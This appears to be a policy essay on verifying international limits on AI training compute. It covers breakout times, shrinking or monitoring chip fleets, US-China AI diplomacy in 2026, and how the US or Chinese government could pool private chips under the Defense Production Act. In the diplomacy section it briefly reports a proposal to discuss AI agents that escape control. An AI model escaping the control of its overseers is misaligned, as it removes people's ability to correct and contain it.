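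Even if every answer is genuine, the chips may also have done other work. Inspectors could estimate how much computing or memory the recorded requests needed and compare that with the fleet's capacity. The essay suggests that the requests should account for more than 95 per cent of that capacity. Ordinary serving fleets would fail this test because demand falls at night. In the ByteDance cluster, for example, serving used about 65 per cent of the chips on average. An operator would have to switch off idle chips under supervision or find other work for them that inspectors could check. Nobody had demonstrated a robust version of this check when the essay appeared, but its author later added that re-running answers and accounting for memory were probably workable at short notice.

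Chips with built-in security features could eventually make much of this unnecessary. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop features that would withstand a capable government, plus more time to install them. Until some method is good enough, the treaty they propose would require operators to switch off any chips that inspectors could not verify. At OpenAI's average revenue of $2.60 per H100e-hour at the end of 2025, a site with 100,000 H100e would lose about $6.2 million a day while switched off.

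The checks would also face legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves out. These may be harder to overcome than the technical problems, because the checks would bring foreign inspectors into the data centres of companies that guard their models closely.

### Keeping, shrinking or watching the fleets

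Scher and colleagues accept that destroying chips would lengthen breakout time, but they doubt that this would be worth losing useful AI services. They are optimistic that strong verification, backed by a willingness to enforce the rules, could stop a violator even if the chips remain in use for serving.

Whether serving fleets could be used to break out depends on small errors in inspectors' accounting, and the acceptable error shrinks as training methods improve. If inspectors could not account for 5 per cent of OpenAI's 870,000 H100e, those 43,500 H100e could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 77 days. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After three years at that rate, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about three days. A registration threshold would by then have to be below a single H100 to be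 as protective as one of 16 H100e is today. This is why the treaty also restricts research into better training methods.

The same percentage error also represents more computing power in a larger fleet. Five per cent of the 10 million H100e held by the largest American owners is 500,000 H100e, while 5 per cent of China's total is 70,000 to 95,000. China would therefore have reason to demand more precise checks on American sites than it accepted on its own.

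Serving could also become dangerous in itself. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence research much just by running. If newer models are capable enough, inspectors would have to know what users ask the models to do, which is harder to check and more intrusive.

A second position is that no check is reliable enough while the chips exist, so fleets must shrink. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries scrapped their chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. A partial cut would have to be very deep. For a run the size of Grok 4's to take a full year, a country could keep only about 46,000 H100e, around 5 per cent of what OpenAI alone used for serving at the end of 2025. If training became three times more efficient each year, the limit would fall to 1,700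 H100e after three years.

The two countries would also disagree about how to share the cuts. Equal ceilings would force the United States to give up far more of its AI services, while equal percentage cuts would preserve its lead of roughly six to one. There is a precedent for unequal ceilings in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each. Japan came to resent the ratio and later withdrew from the treaty.

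Holding the chips at jointly monitored sites would cost less than scrapping them. It would not slow training, but inspectors could notice a violation sooner and shut the site down. Agreeing on where to put the chips would be hard. A host government could expel the inspectors, and American policy is moving away from shared access. On 16 November 2026 the United States announced new controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt.

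The third position accepts that a country could break out, as long as others can detect it and respond in time. The condition is

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

The United States would take about 7 to 19 days to match Grok 4's training run, and China would take 19 to 36, including the time a prepared operator needs to switch its fleet to training. These are probably underestimates, since pooling a whole country's chips would take longer than switching one company's fleet. Still, China would have less time to react to an American breakout than the United States would have to react to a Chinese one. If training became three times as efficient, the ranges would fall to 5 to 17 days for the United States and 9 to 23 for China. Switching the fleets would then take up most of that time, so preparation would become the most important thing to watch for.

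Sanctions would take too long to stop a breakout that took only weeks. The other side would have to disable the data centres or start a large run of its own, and either could lead to a wider conflict. The coalition might be unable to act. In MIRI's draft, the council that approves challenge inspections starts with only the United States and China as members and decides by consensus. Either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites, so each would have to rely on its own intelligence.

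Early detection is the most realistic of the three for now, because it can begin with registers, resident inspectors and sensors. It works better if operators also remove the fast networks from sites that only serve models, since reinstalling them would add months to a breakout and would be hard to hide. Verified serving could become enough if the checks on answers and total work prove reliable outside the laboratory.

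### Diplomacy in late 2026

As far as public accounts show, neither the United States nor China has proposed such a limit in their talks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, at a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry described a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a way to communicate about AI incidents.

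Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described a somewhat wider agenda. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he suggested discussing AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. In November he said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. It is unclear whether the planned November round took place.

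Trump publicly rejected binding international rules on AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, saying the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Trump and Xi met again the same day, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That principle covers the military use of AI and does not restrict training.

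Specialists expect little more in the near term. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said even an incident channel would require both governments to make their companies report serious incidents, and then to agree on which ones to share.

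MIRI's staged plan for its treaty also begins with confidence-building and transparency, so an incident channel could be an early step towards it. A joint register of large clusters would be a much larger step, and the two countries' disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

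## What could a government do with the fleets of private companies?

The United States government could probably obtain a large amount of private computing capacity within weeks by buying it or by placing priority orders with cloud companies. Dividing up whole fleets against their owners' wishes would rely on a power that presidents have barely used since the 1950s. Taking ownership of them would almost certainly require a new law. China's government faces fewer legal obstacles, but the chips it could pool are fewer, more scattered and more varied. In either country, a training run on pooled chips would also need the help of engineers, who could refuse or resign.

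### Four degrees of control

The times in the table are judgements. They cover only legal control of the chips, not the work of switching them to training.

| Degree | What the government decides | Main obstacle | Time to gain control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying capacity | what the rented chips do | other customers hold long leases | days for a small block, months for a large one |
| Priority order | that its order comes first | limits on what a company must supply | 1 to 4 weeks |
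| Compulsory allocation | who gets which chips, and on what terms | a largely untested power | 2 to 8 weeks, unless a court intervenes |
| Ownership | anything the owner could decide | legislation and compensation | many months or years |

A government would have more trouble finding available chips than paying for them. The five largest American owners have 10 million H100e, but other customers are already using most of them. At $3 per H100e-hour, renting one million H100e for 90 days would cost about $6.5 billion, and renting all 10 million would cost about $65 billion if the price did not rise.

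A government that owned OpenAI or Anthropic would acquire the company's leases and staff but few data centres, because both companies mostly rent their chips. Buntz (2026), in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, reports that President Trump said in June that his team would "look into" a public stake in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI firms, payable in stock.

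### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a Korean War law that gives the president broad powers over private industry for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two powers in Title I, the first part of the Act. One is the power to place priority orders, which a company must fill before anyone else's. Agencies use it regularly, including for software and IT services. By default, a company can refuse an order for a service it doesn't perform, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms, but the Commerce Department can override these exceptions.

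Cloud companies normally rent out chips, so an order for half a million H100e at the usual price would fit this power well. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to models, and could argue that supplying raw computing is a service they don't perform. The government could avoid that argument by ordering from the company that owns the chips. For example, an order to SpaceX for Colossus 1 could take priority over Anthropic's lease. The Act also generally protects a company from damages if it breaks another contract to comply, which would remove much of a cloud company's financial reason to resist.

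The other Title I power lets the president require companies to accept contracts, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he chooses. The government used it to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. A president could try to use it to assign a fixed share of every cloud company's chips to a training run and reserve the rest for essential users.

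A court challenge would probably depend on whether the government was asking for an existing service or a new one. Renting chips is an existing service, but designing and training a new model to order may not be. Some federal agencies believe they can make a company supply things it doesn't normally make, but James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, says the Act doesn't clearly say so. Courts have recently been sceptical of executive claims to vast economic powers based on ambiguous wording, and the Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs on that basis. In the government's favour, the Act explicitly authorises some compulsion, and its definition of services includes developing critical technology.

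A company could also claim that its training choices are speech and that an order to change them would violate the First Amendment. The law on this is unsettled. The claim would be stronger against an order to remove a model's safeguards than against an order to supply computing power.

Because disobeying an order can be a crime, Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts sometimes grant within days. A full ruling could also come quickly. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952, during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled less than two months later that he had no authority to do so. The original DPA's power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. A court that ruled as quickly today could stop an improvised training run before it finished, but a government that had prepared might already have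 trained a model larger than Grok 4 by then.

### Threats and uses up to late 2026

President Biden's 2023 AI order relied on Title VII of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the government collect information, so it never tested the act's compulsory powers. The clearest threat to use those powers came on 24 February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday or face consequences, including use of the DPA, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

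By that Friday, the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat and moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Lawfare reported. The dispute was about the terms on which the military could use a model, not about chips, but it suggests that a government may prefer pressure to a lawsuit. Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, warned that using the DPA this way would destroy bipartisan support for it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

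That support matters because Congress has to keep renewing the Act, which was due to expire in September 2026. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the authorities that a stopgap law extended that month. The stopgap generally lasts until 11 December, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), so the Act may soon need another extension.

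CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that the administration used a less coercive part of the Defense Production Act in June, when it authorised voluntary agreements among weapons makers to deal with munitions shortages. AI companies could use a similar agreement to plan a shared run, and the Act would give them a defence against antitrust claims. It may become clearer in early 2027 whether the administration wants such a role. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that a task force announced in October has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do about AI.

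### China's scattered chips

China's 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian property once it has declared a mobilisation, and a Chinese company would be unlikely to block an order in court. There is much less public evidence on how quickly officials could make rival cloud companies combine their chips for a single training run.

The chips may be the larger obstacle. Somala's *Ban the H20* describes how Chinese firms stockpiled chips in 2023 to train their own language models, and how many then gave up. It cites an Alibaba Cloud researcher who observed that many supposed clusters of 10,000 GPUs are really disconnected groups in different places or of different GPU models. Such groups can serve users, but most are too small to add much to a DiLoCo run of a very large model.

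The stock is also mixed. It includes older Nvidia chips, Huawei's Ascend line and other domestic designs, as well as the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia produced over a million H20s in 2024. Each has about 15 per cent of the H100's rated 16-bit speed, so a million of them equal about 150,000 H100e. They would be more useful for generating answers in reinforcement learning. This evidence is from early 2025 or before, and the large sites that Alibaba and Huawei have since built are probably better connected.

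### Epoch AI's national project

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, estimates what the United States could do by the end of 2027 if it pooled private computing and spent the same share of GDP on AI as it once spent on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Those projects peaked at 0.4 and 0.8 per cent of GDP respectively, equivalent to about $122 billion and $244 billion a year in 2025.

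They assumed three years of spending at the Apollo rate, with 80 per cent going to hardware and chip speed per dollar improving by 30 per cent a year. At 40 per cent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, the chips would do 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. They also made a second estimate by projecting Nvidia's sales to American companies, which gave 27 million H100e and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 500 times the compute of Grok 3, the largest run known to them.

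That figure leaves out the losses from combining many sites. With the values used earlier for a state, including 16-bit arithmetic, 27 million H100e would do about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, a fifth as much.

Most of the chips in the estimate did not yet exist. Berg and Ho valued the relevant Nvidia hardware already in the country at $99 billion and expected new hardware worth around $230 billion a year. Over three years, the installed chips would make up about an eighth of the total value and a smaller share of the computing power. But companies were likely to buy about that much new hardware anyway. The government would mainly contribute by pooling the chips. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling alone would multiply the compute behind the largest project by 4 to 5 and bring progress forward by about a year.

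Purchases since then have made the installed fleet more important. The five largest American owners held about 10 million H100e at the end of 2025. If their stock tripled in 2026, as the world's did in 2025, they would have about 30 million by the end of the year. That is more than Berg and Ho expected for the end of 2027, although their figure excludes Google's own chips.

New sites would also need electricity. Berg and Ho calculate that in the hardest case, with every chip in one place, the site would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They note that companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and suggest that the government could use the DPA to speed up orders or requisition electricity from nearby plants. The Act's requisition authority has lapsed, so requisitioning electricity may need a different legal basis.

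The estimate of 7.4 gigawatts is probably too low. Berg and Ho appear to assume that chips running at 40 per cent utilisation draw only 40 per cent of their full power, but chips still draw much of their full power while waiting for data. Without that assumption, the project would need about 18 gigawatts. A government that used installed chips where they stand would avoid most of the problem of supplying this power, because those sites already have it.

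Berg and Ho also warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that a run so much larger than any before it would need a series of trial runs. A war would make the installed fleet more valuable but would not shorten the trials.

### Consolidation in AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast. Its compute forecast has the world's stock of AI chips growing tenfold, to 100 million H100 equivalents, by the end of 2027, with a few owners holding a growing share. It assumes for illustration that OpenAI leads.

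| User | Share of world AI compute, end of 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% |
| Google's AGI development | 6% | 16% |
| xAI | 2% | 12% |
| Meta's AGI development | 4% | 6% |
| China's AGI development | 2–3% | 12% |

In this forecast, the American companies gain their shares through spending and internal decisions, without a government order. Google and Meta, for example, move chips from other uses to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Both start with about 30 per cent of their chips on AGI development, and Google reaches 90 per cent and Meta 80 per cent.

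If Washington then merged the four American efforts in the table, they would have 54 million H100e, 2.7 times as many as OpenAI alone. Merging China's efforts, as the forecast also expects, would matter more to China, because its total share barely grows in the scenario. These numbers are projections that assume very rapid progress, although the forecast of 18 million H100e for the end of 2025 was close to the 20 million chipmakers had sold.

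### One project or several

A merged project could carry out a larger run than any single company, but it might not produce better AI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs the extra compute against more bureaucracy and less innovation. Competing companies try different methods, and the best-run company can pull ahead. With only one project, poor decisions about hiring, data or research priorities would affect the whole effort, and there would be no rival to show that another way worked better.

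Much of this disagreement is about time. Suppose better methods normally cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, the estimate cited earlier. If merging the companies halved that pace, a threefold cut would take two years, which is a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. The slower progress would cancel a 4.5-fold advantage in compute after about two years and nine months, or later if the merger slowed research less. Pooling therefore makes more sense for one urgent run than as a permanent way to organise research.

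China's reaction could also reduce the benefit. Forethought suggests that China might centralise its own efforts, try harder to steal the project's model, or blockade Taiwan to slow the United States. A single project could have stronger security than several companies, but it would also attract more serious attacks.

Forethought tentatively opposes a merger, mainly because it would put so much power in one organisation closely tied to the government. Letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access would partly address this. But a government could withdraw that permission later, whereas independent companies have a commercial reason to keep offering access. Forethought stresses that it is very uncertain about the overall balance.

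### Chips and software that do not match

A state pool would combine Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and each company has its own training programs. Even in a DiLoCo run with one chip family per site, engineers would have to implement the same model for each family and check that the versions learned equally well.

The simplest solution is to use only Nvidia chips. Leaving out Google's 3.4 million H100e and the 660,000 at Project Rainier would reduce the state's 10 million to about 6 million and shrink the run by 40 per cent. The loss would be somewhat smaller because Google also has Nvidia chips.

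Anthropic may be best placed to pool all three chip families, since it already trains and serves its models on them. Adapting another company's model could take several months. Chips that could not join the training in time could still generate answers for reinforcement learning, which requires only the software for running the model.

### Sites abroad

American cloud companies also have data centres in other countries. An American order would bind the company, but the host country could object if its hospitals or ministries lost service. Its courts might intervene, and negotiations could take months.

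The quickest option would be to train on domestic chips and use the foreign sites to help serve American users. Light takes about 30 milliseconds to travel 6,000 km through fibre, so most users would barely notice the distance. But privacy and security rules would prevent some agencies and companies from sending their data abroad.

AI 2027 guesses that about half of the computing outside the United States and China's four largest technology companies serves Chinese users, with much of it in Malaysia and Singapore. China's government could not count on keeping those chips during a confrontation either.

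### The public cost of interrupted services

The public would lose more than the companies' revenue. If each of OpenAI's 910 million weekly users valued a month of access at only $5, losing it would cost them about $4.6 billion in total. Businesses that had built the models into their work could lose much more.

Diverting AI chips would not shut down hospitals' basic records or most government databases, which run on ordinary processors, but it could interrupt newer services such as transcribing doctors' notes, analyzing scans and handling benefit claims. The Pentagon's experience suggests that replacing an AI supplier can take months. When it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, it included a six-month transition during which the company would keep supplying the military.

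Protecting essential users would take relatively little computing. If they needed 5 per cent of the chips, the run would be 5 per cent smaller. Identifying these users would be harder, because a hospital often buys an AI product from a software firm that buys from a laboratory or cloud company. The laboratory may not know which requests come from a hospital. Officials could draw up a rough list in a few weeks and correct it as complaints arrived, but some patients could be harmed in the meantime.

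### Engineers who must agree to help

The DPA can oblige a company to perform a contract, but it can't stop employees from resigning. A large run depends on people who know why the last one failed, which settings are fragile and which data to leave out. A merged run would also require rival companies to share this knowledge. Unwilling staff could delay the run by being overly cautious, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from good engineering.

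Some companies might cooperate willingly. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current path. Anthropic's refusal in February shows that a company may accept military work and still resist particular uses. Staff would probably ask what the new model was for before agreeing to build it.

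### What could be settled in weeks

These estimates are judgements for the United States, and they assume that the government treats the matter as urgent.

| Issue | Possible within weeks | Likely to take months or longer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal control | contracts and priority orders for existing cloud services | contested allocation, ownership |
| Chips and software | an Nvidia-only pool, using one laboratory's program | one model on all three chip families |
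| Sites abroad | leaving them to serve users | bringing them into the run |
| Essential users | a rough list and a protected share of chips | replacements for the services they lose |
| Engineers | one willing laboratory | shared work among rivals, or replacing staff who leave |

A government in a hurry would therefore do best to choose one willing laboratory and use priority orders to get it more Nvidia chips from cloud companies. Any large switch would still require weeks or months of testing, so rehearsing with the companies beforehand would probably save more time than a stronger law.
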